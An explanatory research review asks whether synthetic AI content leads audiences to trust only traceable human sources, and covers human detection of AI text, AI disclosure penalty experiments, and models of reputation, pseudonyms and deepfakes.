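# Does AI-generated content make audiences trust only sources traceable to identifiable humans?

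## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Synthetic content is material made entirely or mostly by such software. It is very cheap to produce, and much of it passes for human work. Many people in media and technology therefore expect audiences to ask who is responsible for a post or an article, and to stop believing material with no identifiable author.

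Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made this argument in a set of 20 slides on 31 December 2025. In The Keyword's summary, trust will depend more on who shares something than on how it looks. TechSpot quotes Mosseri as expecting people to go from assuming that what they see is real to "starting with skepticism". Kahn (2026), a journalist at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, applied the idea to news in *Journalists will have to prove they’re human*. Kahn predicts that audiences will want a real person behind the words, and points to the popularity of newsletter writers whose personality is part of the appeal. Kahn adds that personality may not be enough, because AI can imitate it, and expects growing interest in tools that authenticate writing. The evidence offered is thin, mostly an impression that Reddit users have begun accusing one another of being bots.

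The claim is a chain of three links:

1. Synthetic content lowers trust in material whose origin readers cannot check.
2. Audiences respond by favouring identifiable humans.
3. In the strong form, audiences trust nothing else.

Any step in the chain could fail. People might lose trust in unsigned posts and then turn to a broadcaster, or to nobody, rather than to identifiable people. The strong form of the claim also requires much more than a preference for signed work. If readers rate their trust in a signed article at 70 out of 100 and in an unsigned one at 55, they prefer the signed article but still trust the unsigned one to some degree.

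All three links also claim that something has changed. Readers may well have preferred signed work long before AI could generate an essay, so a test has to compare people who have encountered synthetic content, or at least thought about it, with people who have not. Encountering it and thinking about it are different conditions. According to *Echoes of Doubt*, an article on teaching people about generative AI, internet users encounter misinformation less often than is commonly assumed, while public concern about it is fairly high. The first link could therefore depend more on worry than on experience.

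### From anonymous to traceable

Sources can be roughly ranked by how much a reader can find out about them. An anonymous source has no name and no lasting record linking its statements. A pseudonymous source keeps one name, so readers can look up what it wrote before, but the name does not publicly lead to a legal identity. A named source shows a personal name, whether or not anyone has checked it. A traceable source has a name that leads to a real person whom others can hold to account.

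Suppose four texts claim that a town's reservoir is contaminated. The first is an unsigned post. It gives readers nothing to look up, and its author loses nothing if the claim is false. The second comes from an account that has written about local water under one pseudonym for ten years. Readers can check how its earlier warnings turned out, and its owner has a reputation to lose, although nobody can telephone or sue them. The third is a post signed "Laura Bennett, environmental engineer", with a portrait, but both the engineer and the portrait are invented. The fourth is a newspaper report. Its writer has an editor, and its publisher has an address, prints corrections and can be sued.

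The invented engineer ranks above the pseudonym if readers judge by the name alone, but below it if they judge by what they can check. An experiment that adds a made-up byline to a text therefore measures the effect of a displayed name, which may be quite different from the effect of a traceable person. Some readers do check whether the author is real. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected critical Amazon reviews and found buyers complaining that an "author doesn't exist". LinkedIn posts are easier to trace, since they usually come with a real name, an employer, and colleagues who can contradict them.

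Even to people who know someone, a familiar style seems to be weak evidence of who wrote a message, and a poor substitute for tracing the message to its source. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a chat system from ten years of one researcher's private messages and had it talk to that researcher's friends and colleagues. When the system and a human friend both posed as the researcher, people picked the system as the real one in 7 of 10 rounds. When the real researcher took part, people chose correctly in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and the sample is far too small to show that the imitation was perfect.

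Two other kinds of assurance are separate from the ladder. The first, proof of personhood, confirms that an account belongs to a real human without revealing which one, so a pseudonymous writer can have it and stay pseudonymous. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a version in *Personhood credentials* and contrasted it with identity verification, in which a platform or employer checks who somebody is, usually against a document. The second, institutional reputation, belongs to the outlet. An unsigned editorial in a well-known newspaper has no named author, but readers know the newspaper is responsible for it.

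The ladder describes what a source shows its readers, but software can sometimes infer more. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, a leading Anthropic model, single comments by very active Reddit users, with no web access and no list of candidates. It named the correct username for 69% of the comments. If a prolific writer drops their pseudonym for one post, that post may therefore still be linked to it.

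### Where trust might go instead

Kahn forecasts that audiences will turn to known individuals, but they might turn to known institutions instead. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) sets out a model in which a sufficiently trustworthy newspaper gains readers as misinformation spreads. A third possibility is that audiences will place some trust in a writer just for being human. Adler and colleagues do not forecast what audiences will like, but the personhood credential they propose proves only that its holder is human, so it would help a writer win readers only if audiences did place some trust in that fact.

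Audiences might also become cynical about everything, or carry on much as before. An experiment by Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, fits the last possibility. Participants rated posts without AI labels or author names. Posts reworked by AI scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness on a five-point scale than posts written by people alone, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Readers who don't suspect AI use have no reason to change their habits. However, the experiment covered only human drafts edited by AI, and it can't show what years of exposure might do.

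| Prediction | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Known individuals | Once people think about synthetic content, a checked personal name gains more trust or more readers than it did before, even at an outlet they already know |
| Known institutions | Readers move to established outlets, and a personal name on the article makes little difference there |
| Confirmed but unnamed humans | Proof of personhood earns an unnamed account about as much as a checked name would |
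| General cynicism | Ratings fall for authentic and fabricated items alike, and no kind of source gains |
| Little change | Ratings and reading habits stay roughly where they were, whatever people say about their worries |

Several of these predictions could be true at once, for different audiences or kinds of content, and they are easy to confuse. Readers who trust a signed newspaper article may be trusting the journalist or the newspaper, and a study can separate the two only by varying the byline and the outlet independently. A low rating for an article labelled as AI-made shows that readers dislike AI authorship, but it does little to settle whether they need an identifiable author, since they might be just as content with an unnamed human as with a famous one.

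### Trust, demand and discernment

Surveys and experiments measure trust as how far people say they believe a source or an item. Demand is how much they use, visit or pay for it. The two can move in opposite directions, so a survey of trust alone can mislead about demand. The clearest case comes from Campante and colleagues, who asked readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German daily, to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones, which most found very hard. Afterwards these readers rated every news source in the survey lower than a comparison group did, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, yet over the next three days they visited its pages about 2.5% more. The researchers' explanation is that AI makes all sources less reliable but reduces a careful newspaper's reliability less than its competitors', so the newspaper becomes more useful by comparison.

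Discernment is the ability to rate true or authentic items above false or fabricated ones. Suppose readers give true articles an average of 70 out of 100 and false ones 50, and after a warning about AI they give 50 and 30. Trust has dropped by 20 points, but discernment, the gap between the two averages, is still 20 points. If the ratings had changed to 68 and 30 instead, average trust would have fallen by 11 points, but the gap would have nearly doubled. Average trust alone is therefore not enough to distinguish cynicism from better judgement.

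In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found some signs of the cynical pattern. Their 1,054 participants rated news fragments on two scales, from machine to human and from fake to legitimate. One cluster of participants rated everything low, regardless of its origin, and another rated everything high. After about 30 fragments, accuracy declined and participants became more likely to answer "fake", which the researchers attributed to fatigue.

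Another reason to keep the two scales separate is that AI can summarise a real event correctly and a person can lie about it, so someone who identifies AI text perfectly may still believe false things.

### How well people tell AI text from human text

Readers would have little need to know who wrote a text if they could recognise AI-generated writing and discount it piece by piece. Otherwise, they have to base their suspicion on something other than the words, such as the source, or suspect everyone.

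The best-known evidence predates ChatGPT. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people judged personal profiles like those on job, dating and home-rental sites. In the three main experiments, participants correctly judged whether a person or AI had written a profile 50 to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Paying them for correct answers or giving them immediate feedback didn't help much.

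The participants did, however, rely on consistent cues. They took family topics and first-person writing as signs of a human writer, although neither distinguished human profiles from AI ones. They also took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, although these were more common in human profiles. If they had relied only on nonsense and repetition, they would have been right about 59% of the time. The researchers then selected AI profiles that matched these mistaken ideas, and people judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles written by humans.

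Newer work mostly agrees. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found accuracy clustering around chance. Voices were easiest to identify and text hardest, with only 2 of 24 estimates for text clearly above 50%. That count is slightly too low because Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of judges, so a study with two judges could not count as clearly above 50% even if both were nearly perfect. In one such study, of application essays, the two judges scored 97% and 99%. Alertness also seems to matter. In a small chat experiment by Kober and colleagues, which the review includes, participants who knew that their partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who weren't warned.

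Joos and colleagues asked participants directly whether AI had altered the LinkedIn posts. Participants answered correctly 49.1% of the time, or 56.5% when "don't know" answers are excluded. They recognised 67% of the human posts but only 43% of the altered ones, because they assumed a person had written the post when they were unsure. Loth and colleagues also found that people could not reliably detect AI writing, but about 98% of their fragments were machine-generated, so the comparison includes very little human writing.

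*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) shows the decline most clearly. Each of its 3,824 human judges saw two short answers to a question about a story, one by a person and one by a GPT model, and had to pick out the AI answer or, in the other version of the task, the human one. Judges were scored on sensitivity, where zero means guessing and higher is better. Against GPT-4, they scored 1.36 at finding the AI answer and 1.10 at finding the human one. Against GPT-5, the scores fell to 0.77 and 0.27, still above chance. People were missing detectable differences, since a simple statistical model using features such as typing errors and punctuation could separate GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, and GPT-5, acting as judge, scored about 2 on both tasks.

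Some people can identify AI-generated articles. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to judge whether non-fiction articles were written by humans or AI. In the first round of 60 articles, the five who often used language models for writing caught 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones. The other four caught 56.7% and mislabeled about half of the human articles, but were nearly as confident as the frequent users. Across 300 articles, the majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong once.

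The sample was only five people, and the researchers recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of an early top performer. One of the five caught only 17% of the articles written by a newer model, OpenAI's o1-pro, and none when the model had instructions to sound more human. Zhao and colleagues found a weaker version of the same advantage among frequent chatbot users, who were better at picking out GPT-5's answer but no better at picking out the human one.

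Other small studies also suggest that detection depends on who is reading and how hard the writer tried to disguise the use of AI. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), an informed reader who did not know the origin of each text identified 54 of 60 research introductions by Claude as machine-written. Two raters in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) were good at spotting AI-written survey answers, probably because the respondents had made little effort to disguise them. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with graduate training in creative writing gave lower ratings to prose that a software detector could recognise as AI, while other college-educated readers did not seem to mind it. Further training the model on books removed most of what the detector picked up.

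Readers who cannot tell whether a text is AI-written can now ask a general-purpose AI model. Desai and colleagues tested such models on some 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one in nearly 10,000 human texts, matching a leading specialised detector. Texts that expressed human ideas in AI-written prose were harder to classify, and even Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who or what wrote the prose in only 81% of such cases. The first link's condition, that readers cannot check where a text came from, therefore depends partly on whether they bother to ask. The answer concerns only who or what wrote the text, not whether it is true.

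## Why cheap fabrication might favour known sources

Readers can rarely check every fact in a text, so they rely on its source. Economists, game theorists and philosophers have each given reasons why readers should rely on the source more when fabrication is easy. Their arguments favour quite different sources, and a personal name matters in only some of them.

### When more noise helps a trusted source

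In the model by Campante and colleagues, readers want to learn some fact, and each source sends them a signal, which is a report that may be somewhat wrong. The signal's variance measures how widely the source's reports scatter around the truth. Readers want accuracy, so demand for a source falls as its variance rises. Generative AI raises every source's variance by up to Δ, because fabricated pictures, quotations and documents can slip into anyone's reporting. A trustworthy source catches some of these fabrications, so its variance rises by only αΔ, where α lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for sources with better defences.

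For illustration, suppose readers divide their attention between two sources in proportion to 1/variance. The trusted source starts with a variance of 1 and the unknown one with a variance of 2. AI then adds Δ = 3.

| Situation | Variance, trusted source | Variance, unknown source | Trusted source's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Trusted source keeps out two-thirds of the new error (α = 1/3) | 2 | 5 | 71% |
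| It keeps out half (α = 1/2) | 2.5 | 5 | 67% |
| It keeps out none (α = 1) | 4 | 5 | 56% |

With α = 1/3, the trusted source is half as precise as before, but it gains share because the unknown source has lost more precision.

The other rows show that a good reputation does not guarantee this. Under the illustrative rule, the trusted source gains only if α is smaller than the ratio of the two original variances, here 1/2. The threshold does not depend on Δ. A more accurate source would have to keep out more of the new error, because the same amount of noise raises its variance by a larger proportion. With a starting variance of 0.5, it would have to keep out more than three-quarters. A different rule for dividing attention would change the threshold. Campante and colleagues attach the same kind of condition to their result, which holds only for "sufficiently" trustworthy outlets.

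A trusted source's share of attention can also grow while the amount it receives falls. If people respond to the noise by cutting their total attention to news by a tenth, a source whose share rises from 67% to 71% gets less attention than before.

Campante and colleagues extend the model by letting outlets choose how much to spend on keeping fabrications out. Higher-quality outlets invest more, and the trustworthy ones can then charge higher prices and still sell more, while the others have to cut their prices. This would concentrate readers on a few well-known outlets, but it has little to do with bylines. α describes how well a source checks its material, so a careful pseudonymous specialist may have a low α, while a famous columnist who repeats claims without checking them may have an α of 1. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment found the combination the model predicts, lower trust with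 more visits, but only for one newspaper and its existing readers.

Readers also have to know which sources are careful. *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) reaches a much gloomier result by assuming that many do not. In its model, a share ω of readers recognises falsehoods without effort. The rest cannot recognise them and divide their time among producers according to how much each one publishes. A false report costs θ times as much to make as a true one, with θ below 1. If both groups value news equally, the condition for a market without falsehoods simplifies to ω + θ > 1.

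Suppose 60% of readers can recognise falsehoods and a false report costs half as much to produce as a true one. These two figures, 0.6 and 0.5, sum to 1.1, and lying is unprofitable. If AI lowers the cost of a false report to 30% of that of a true one, the sum falls to 0.9 and falsehoods make up 59% of new reports, using the value in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's charts for how strongly attention responds to supply. They expect AI to lower the relative cost of falsehoods. They think it will probably also reduce the share of readers who can recognise them, because producers will use AI to disguise falsehoods more than readers will use it to check them.

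Producers in this model can't build a reputation, so one who lies today earns just as much tomorrow. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet acknowledge that adding reputation might matter a good deal, and cite the newspaper experiment as a reason to think so. The two models therefore differ mainly in whether readers can tell who deserves their attention, which presumably varies by market. A subscriber knows roughly how careful a daily paper is, while someone scrolling through short videos may have no idea how careful their makers are.

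Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet also describe a threat to newspapers that a good reputation would not remove. If a chatbot blends several newspapers' reporting into one answer, its users may never learn whose reporting it was, and the newspapers lose the visits that pay for their work.

### Why free names make newcomers suspect

Long before language models, online groups faced people who could lie, disappear and return under a new name. In the late 1990s, a woman in a support group invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. After members exposed her, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse and then others, and in the last report she was claiming to be dying of AIDS. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses her case to introduce a game-theoretic model that explains how a community is affected when people can easily take new names.

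In every round of the game, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. If one cheats a cooperating partner, the cheat earns 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, both earn nothing. Everyone can see the full record attached to every name, and in each round some players leave and others join. The argument then runs as follows:

1. When names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round by cheating them back. Cheating gains 1 point now and costs 2 in the next round, so it doesn't pay for anyone likely to stay.
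2. When new names are free, a cheat can drop the old name and return looking like a newcomer. If the group treats newcomers well, the cheat goes unpunished.
3. The group therefore has to make a new name worth less than an old one. Its established members exploit newcomers for a while, which Friedman and Resnick call making them pay their dues. Anyone with a good record then has something to lose by discarding it.
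4. Honest newcomers pay too, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats.

The loss grows with turnover, so open forums with a constant stream of new members lose the most. If all players always cooperated, each would earn 1 point per round. With dues, the average falls to 1 − r/(2 − r), where r is the share of players replaced each round. The group loses about 5% of its potential earnings at 10% turnover and about 11% at 20%.

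In theory, a group could treat newcomers less harshly. All its members could stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, which would deter cheating, but a single mistake would end cooperation. Or the group could demand dues from newcomers only after a round in which someone cheated, but in a large group someone does so by mistake in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than requiring dues from newcomers. Established members must be better off than newcomers by enough to make cheating and returning as a newcomer unprofitable, and the least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer points from newcomers to established members.

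People without a reputation often get worse terms. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices. When strangers traded cards for the game *Magic* online, the one without a reputation had to mail their card first and trust the other to send theirs.

An entry fee would deter cheats as dues do, since they would have to pay again for every new name. But a fee high enough to deter rich players would keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick prefer irreplaceable pseudonyms, with an intermediary giving each person at most one for each community, or "arena". Because people can't escape a bad record by changing names, the group can welcome newcomers who use these pseudonyms and treat anyone with an ordinary, disposable name as a risk. Cooperation then reaches the same level as it would under real names.

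The intermediary can certify pseudonyms without knowing which one belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with an envelope. An applicant writes a pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks her signature, makes sure she has not applied before, and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, so the applicant now has a certified pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen. Cryptographers call the digital version a blind signature, and the personhood credentials of Adler and colleagues serve the same purpose.

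It has weaknesses. An intermediary who sees a new pseudonym appear can guess that it belongs to the latest applicant, unless people wait before using theirs. People can also get extra pseudonyms by borrowing friends' identities.

Names were already free in 2001, so AI did not create this problem, but it probably makes some of the dues that communities demand of newcomers easier to fake. If a forum makes new members prove themselves through months of helpful posts, one person with a language model can now raise dozens of respectable-looking accounts at once. Dues in money or waiting time are harder to fake. On this reasoning, synthetic content should push communities to treat newcomers more harshly or to limit how many names each person can have. Neither requires anyone to publish a legal name. In another case that Friedman and Resnick describe, a teenager deceived a support group of about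 400 parents of premature babies for months, and the group responded by having a coordinator confirm that members were such parents. Even so, many members stopped posting, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

The game fits trading and forum conduct better than it fits news. Its players can always see who cheated, but readers of a false report may never learn that it was false. The game also offers nothing to a source who won't stay in the community. A nurse who creates an account to report falsified records at one hospital has no reputation in the group and no time to build one. The group will distrust her for the same reason it distrusts a returning liar, even if everything she wrote is true.

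### What a speaker has to lose

Biologists similarly ask why animals' signals stay honest when cheating would benefit the cheater. *How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) borrows their answer, costly signalling theory. Some signals are hard to produce. Only a healthy peacock can sustain a huge tail, so the tail is good evidence of health. Other signals are easy to produce, but faking them brings punishment. Some sparrows have a patch of feathers that marks them as strong fighters, and other sparrows attack or exclude a bird when they discover that its patch is misleading.

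Human speech mostly works like the sparrow's patch, in that anyone can lie but liars risk being punished. People remember them and gossip about them, while reliable informants gain status. Someone who claims to be certain persuades more people than someone who says "maybe", but suffers more if the claim turns out to be false.

A long, polished article used to show that somebody had spent time on it. AI removes most of that work, but losing a reputation is as damaging as ever. Readers who follow this logic should therefore pay less attention to how a text looks and more to what its source would lose by being wrong. This is close to the prediction that audiences will trust only identifiable authors. Marsili points out that AI systems have no reputation to lose, but the companies that build them do, which gives those companies a reason to reduce errors.

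Sensible readers trust anonymous writers less because those writers risk nothing. This gives the writers a reason to become less anonymous. On 4chan, a message board built around unnamed posts, some users take the trouble to photograph themselves with the date and time, or to use codes that link their posts to one another. The codes make these users pseudonymous rather than anonymous.

Pseudonymous writers have less reputation at stake than people who use their own names. If the X account SwiftOnSecurity, known for good advice on computer security, began spreading nonsense, its reputation online would suffer, but the owner's colleagues and neighbours might never hear of it. A pseudonymous writer can also invent a degree or a profession. Other things being equal, Marsili expects a pseudonymous source to be more reliable than an anonymous one and less reliable than a person speaking under their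 own name.

Other things are often not equal, and Marsili's own examples show several ways in which a real name fails to keep its owner honest:

- Donald Trump, challenged about false crime statistics that he had reposted from a neo-Nazi account, replied that it was only a retweet and hadn't come from him.
- In a community of flat-earthers, a member who posts new "proof" gains standing by spreading a falsehood.
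- One operator, Mike Adams, ran more than 400 fake-news websites, so exposing one of them left the rest in business.

People who are identifiable can also be held accountable for the wrong thing. Mark Tykocinski resigned as president of Thomas Jefferson University after people discovered that he had "liked" contentious posts. His name made him answerable for being controversial, regardless of whether the posts were accurate. Named speakers have an incentive to say what their audience will accept, which encourages them to tell the truth only if the audience cares about truth and can find it out.

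Wikipedia is the clearest counterexample to the idea that reliable knowledge needs traceable authors. Its contributors are largely anonymous or pseudonymous, and Marsili attributes its reliability to close community oversight and incentives for good contributions. Every change stays in a public history, and other editors can demand a source or undo the change, so a false sentence faces scrutiny whoever wrote it. In the variance model, these procedures keep α low.

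The Wikipedia example is evidence against the need for named authors, but it also supports the importance of known institutions, because readers mainly trust a website whose practices they know rather than its unknown contributors. The research that Marsili cites for it dates from 2008 and 2018, when a plausible false article still took a person some time to write. If fabrications now arrive faster than volunteers can check them, Wikipedia's procedures may work less well.

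Much of Marsili's account is a framework for research, and some of its claims, such as that likes and follower counts draw people away from accuracy, are conjecture. But it cites two findings from other researchers that are relevant to the rival economic models. People are quite good at telling reliable news outlets from unreliable ones, which supports Campante and colleagues' assumption that readers can find the careful sources. But when people judge individual news items, they mistake true ones for false more often than false ones for true, so honest sources could also lose some readers if suspicion grows.

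### Whether fake recordings push belief back onto people

Readers of text have always depended on the writer's word, but recordings used to be different. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that people can fall back on audio and video when someone's word is in dispute.

According to Rini, recordings support testimony in two ways. First, they correct particular lies. Richard Nixon denied for months that he knew of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his own office showed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the investigation. Second, they discourage lies, because people who know that a camera may have been running have a reason to be careful. Rini considers the second effect more important.

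A recording can do this only if viewers don't have to take anyone's word for it. Someone who watches a video seems to see what happened, including details that the person holding the camera never noticed. Deepfakes, videos or audio fabricated with machine learning, threaten this independence. A viewer who knows that anyone could have made the clip has to ask who made it. The clip then becomes more testimony and can no longer serve as an outside check on it. In an interview reported in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Rini feared that people would have only the messenger's reputation to rely on.

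This seems to be a strong argument for traceable sources, but fake recordings would make viewers depend more on known people while also making those people harder to hold to account. Reputation keeps people honest only if others can catch them lying, and recordings are one of the best ways to catch them. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied harassing a reporter, who then released an audio recording. He said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he only heard it from inside his body. The public did not believe him, and he resigned. A decade later, he could have called the recording a deepfake. Axios notes the same danger, that people who can disown a recording have less reason to behave well.

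In *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, Sorell (2022) discusses Rini's view alongside that of the philosopher Don Fallis, who sees the damage as more modest. Fallis thinks the spread of deepfakes makes videos in general weaker evidence. An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe, and that a video of the handover would emerge in half of such cases. If one in 1,000 innocent ministers faced a fake video, seeing one would raise the probability of guilt from 10% to 98%. If one in 20 did, it would raise the probability to 53%.

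If the video comes from a newspaper that publishes every genuine clip it receives and stops nine out of ten fakes, the probability of guilt rises again to 92%, whether or not we know who filmed it. On Fallis's view, then, a source helps to the extent that it filters out fakes.

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) rejects Rini's assumption that viewers rely either on their own eyes or on one particular person's word. Habgood-Coote thinks that they have always relied on something in between, a practice of making, editing and publishing recordings, with rules that its members enforce. Similarly, someone using a thermometer doesn't trust any single individual, but does depend on the people who designed, built and maintained it to have done their jobs.

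The history of photography supports this. Digital cameras and editing software made it easy to alter news pictures, and newsrooms adopted them anyway. Habgood-Coote quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who explains that trust in such pictures survived because altering them is unprofessional and photographers who do it face punishment. On this account, a deceptive deepfake breaks the rules of the practice, and enough deepfakes of this kind would weaken the practice. The remedy is to enforce the rules, and viewers do not have to investigate each person who films something.

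Habgood-Coote also doubts that recordings are as special as Rini suggests. If people can check one source's testimony against that of other independent sources, they could still expose liars after losing faith in video.

The reply works best where an institution can punish someone, as when a news agency dismisses a photographer for faking a picture. No comparable body oversees an unknown account that posts a video after an explosion. Rini's description seems more accurate there, since viewers have to ask who filmed the video or wait until someone they trust has checked it.

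### Where the theories disagree about names

The economic and signalling accounts all predict that readers will favour a source they know something about, but their predictions differ when only the name changes.

| Change | Variance model | Cheap-pseudonym model | Costly signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known newspaper adds the journalist's name to an article | No gain, unless the name shows that someone checked more carefully | Little gain, since the newspaper cannot easily abandon its own name | Some gain, since the journalist's reputation is now at stake too |
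| A new account displays a checked legal name | No gain until readers can judge how careful it is | Large gain, since its owner cannot start again under another name | Large gain, since a lie can follow its owner into work and private life |
| A new account gets a pseudonym that its owner cannot replace | No gain until readers can judge how careful it is | As large a gain as from a legal name | A smaller gain, since the damage from a lie stays online |

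The sharpest disagreement is over the second and third changes. For Friedman and Resnick, a legal name adds nothing once people cannot discard their pseudonyms, while for Marsili it still adds something because more of a person's life depends on it. How much these views differ depends on how much of the internet one pseudonym covers. If a seller had to use the same pseudonym on every auction site, a single fraud would damage their reputation on all of them, almost as it would under their real name. Friedman and Resnick accept this, but point out that using one pseudonym more widely also links activities that people want to keep apart, such as selling children's toys and selling sex toys.

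Rini's argument implies that viewers should want to know who filmed a clip even when a respected outlet publishes it. If Habgood-Coote is right, the outlet's standards should be enough.

None of these theories supports the strong claim that audiences trust only traceable people. A source that gives no legal name can still check its facts well, build a long track record or work under strict editors, and each gives readers a reason to believe it.

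All the theories also predict that a byline from Laura Bennett, an invented engineer, will not make readers trust a post more. If readers do trust her post more than an unsigned one, accountability cannot explain the difference.

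## Experiments on content labelled or suspected as AI-made

AI makes a byline like Laura Bennett's more valuable only if readers have become warier of posts without one. Most experiments test the simpler question of whether people who are told AI wrote a text rate it lower than people who believe a person wrote it. This drop in ratings is known as the AI disclosure penalty. Both groups usually read the same text, so its quality can't explain the difference.

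### How large the penalty is

Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues (2022) reported the best-known test on news in *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less*. They showed 4,034 Americans real headlines about COVID-19, half true and half false, and asked them to rate each one's accuracy from 1 to 4. In the first experiment, each participant saw headlines attributed either all to human reporters or all to "AI reporters". In the second, each participant saw some of both.

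UVA Darden, the business school of co-author Luca Cian, describes the result as a fall in trust of 7 to 14 percentage points. The paper also uses percentage points, but the figures appear to be hundredths of a point on the four-point scale. The average rating was about 2.6, and the AI attribution lowered it by 0.076 in the first experiment and 0.145 in the second, or 2.5% and 4.8% of the scale's range.

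The effect was small but very consistent. In the first experiment, 41 of the 42 headlines got lower ratings when they were attributed to an AI reporter. Ratings fell by 0.068 points for true headlines and 0.085 for false ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The attribution therefore made readers more doubtful but did not clearly help them tell true headlines from false ones.

The same participants were much harsher about AI reporters in general. They rated how far they trusted an AI reporter to write accurate headlines and how capable they thought it was of doing so. The average rating was 2.57 out of 5, compared with 3.30 for a human reporter. Relative to how widely the answers varied, this gap is about ten times as large as the effect on the headlines. A survey that asks people whether they trust AI journalism may therefore greatly overstate how much they would mark down a particular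 story.

Trust drops more when participants judge a person or a firm. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when participants were told that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had checked it. It fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI.

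A student knows who the professor is and where to complain, yet trust fell all the same. Being identifiable evidently doesn't cancel the penalty.

A later paper by Schilke and Reimann, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), examined why disclosing AI use lowers trust. In its vignette experiment, disclosure made a person's way of working seem less typical, which made the person seem less committed, then less authentic, and so less trustworthy. None of these three judgements about typicality, commitment and authenticity concerns whether the work is correct, so someone could accept every sentence of an AI-written report and still think less of the colleague who sent it.

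In the largest project, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. In most of them, all participants read a poem or story by ChatGPT, but some believed a person had written it. Believing that AI was the author lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an article from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross.

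Raj and colleagues tried many ways to reduce the penalty for AI authorship, including changing the narrator, replacing human characters with aliens, having participants first read about AI's impressive emotional abilities, and describing the AI as a tool in human hands. None worked reliably. In the last experiment, 1,572 people read prize-winning short stories from a writing competition. Believing that AI had written a story lowered its appeal by 0.393 points, nearly the same as the 0.390-point drop from believing that a person had written it with AI.

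*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports that the writing's perceived authenticity fell along with its ratings. But a short story cannot be false in the way a headline can, so these experiments measure appreciation more than belief.

### Where the penalty disappears or reverses

Ptaszek and Metzger (2026), in *Equally Credible?*, labelled news articles and social media posts as written by AI or by a human. Participants found AI-labelled and human-labelled content about equally credible, except that they rated social media posts labelled as human slightly higher. They used similar cues to judge both, and their earlier attitudes to AI made no difference.

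The effect of disclosing AI involvement may depend on when readers learn of it. In *Perceptions of AI-generated news*, Long (2025) reports preliminary results from an experiment with 997 people. A byline crediting AI, or AI and a human together, did not significantly change an article's credibility when readers saw it at the start. When they learned only later that AI had been involved, they rated both the article and its source as less credible.

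In a study from China, *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) asked 433 people to rate the credibility of eight posts about food and health from 1 to 5. GPT-4 had written all eight in the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, and half of them repeated known rumours. The survey software randomly chose which posts carried a red notice saying they had been "detected as being generated by AI". The table shows the ratings implied by the researchers' statistical model, as differences from the rating of a true post with the notice.

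| | Without the notice | With the notice |
|---|---|---|
| True posts | +0.21 | 0 |
| False posts | −0.63 | +0.09 |

The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false ones by 0.71, which Lin and Zhang call a truth-falsity crossover. Participants rated true posts 0.84 points above false ones without the notice, but this gap disappeared when the notice was shown.

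Lin and Zhang suggest that people see AI as objective but cold. They think the notice therefore makes a rumour seem impartial and factual, while a sound explanation no longer seems to come from an expert. They also point to favourable attitudes to AI in China. Consistent with this, the notice raised ratings of false posts about food less among participants with more negative views of AI, though it still raised them.

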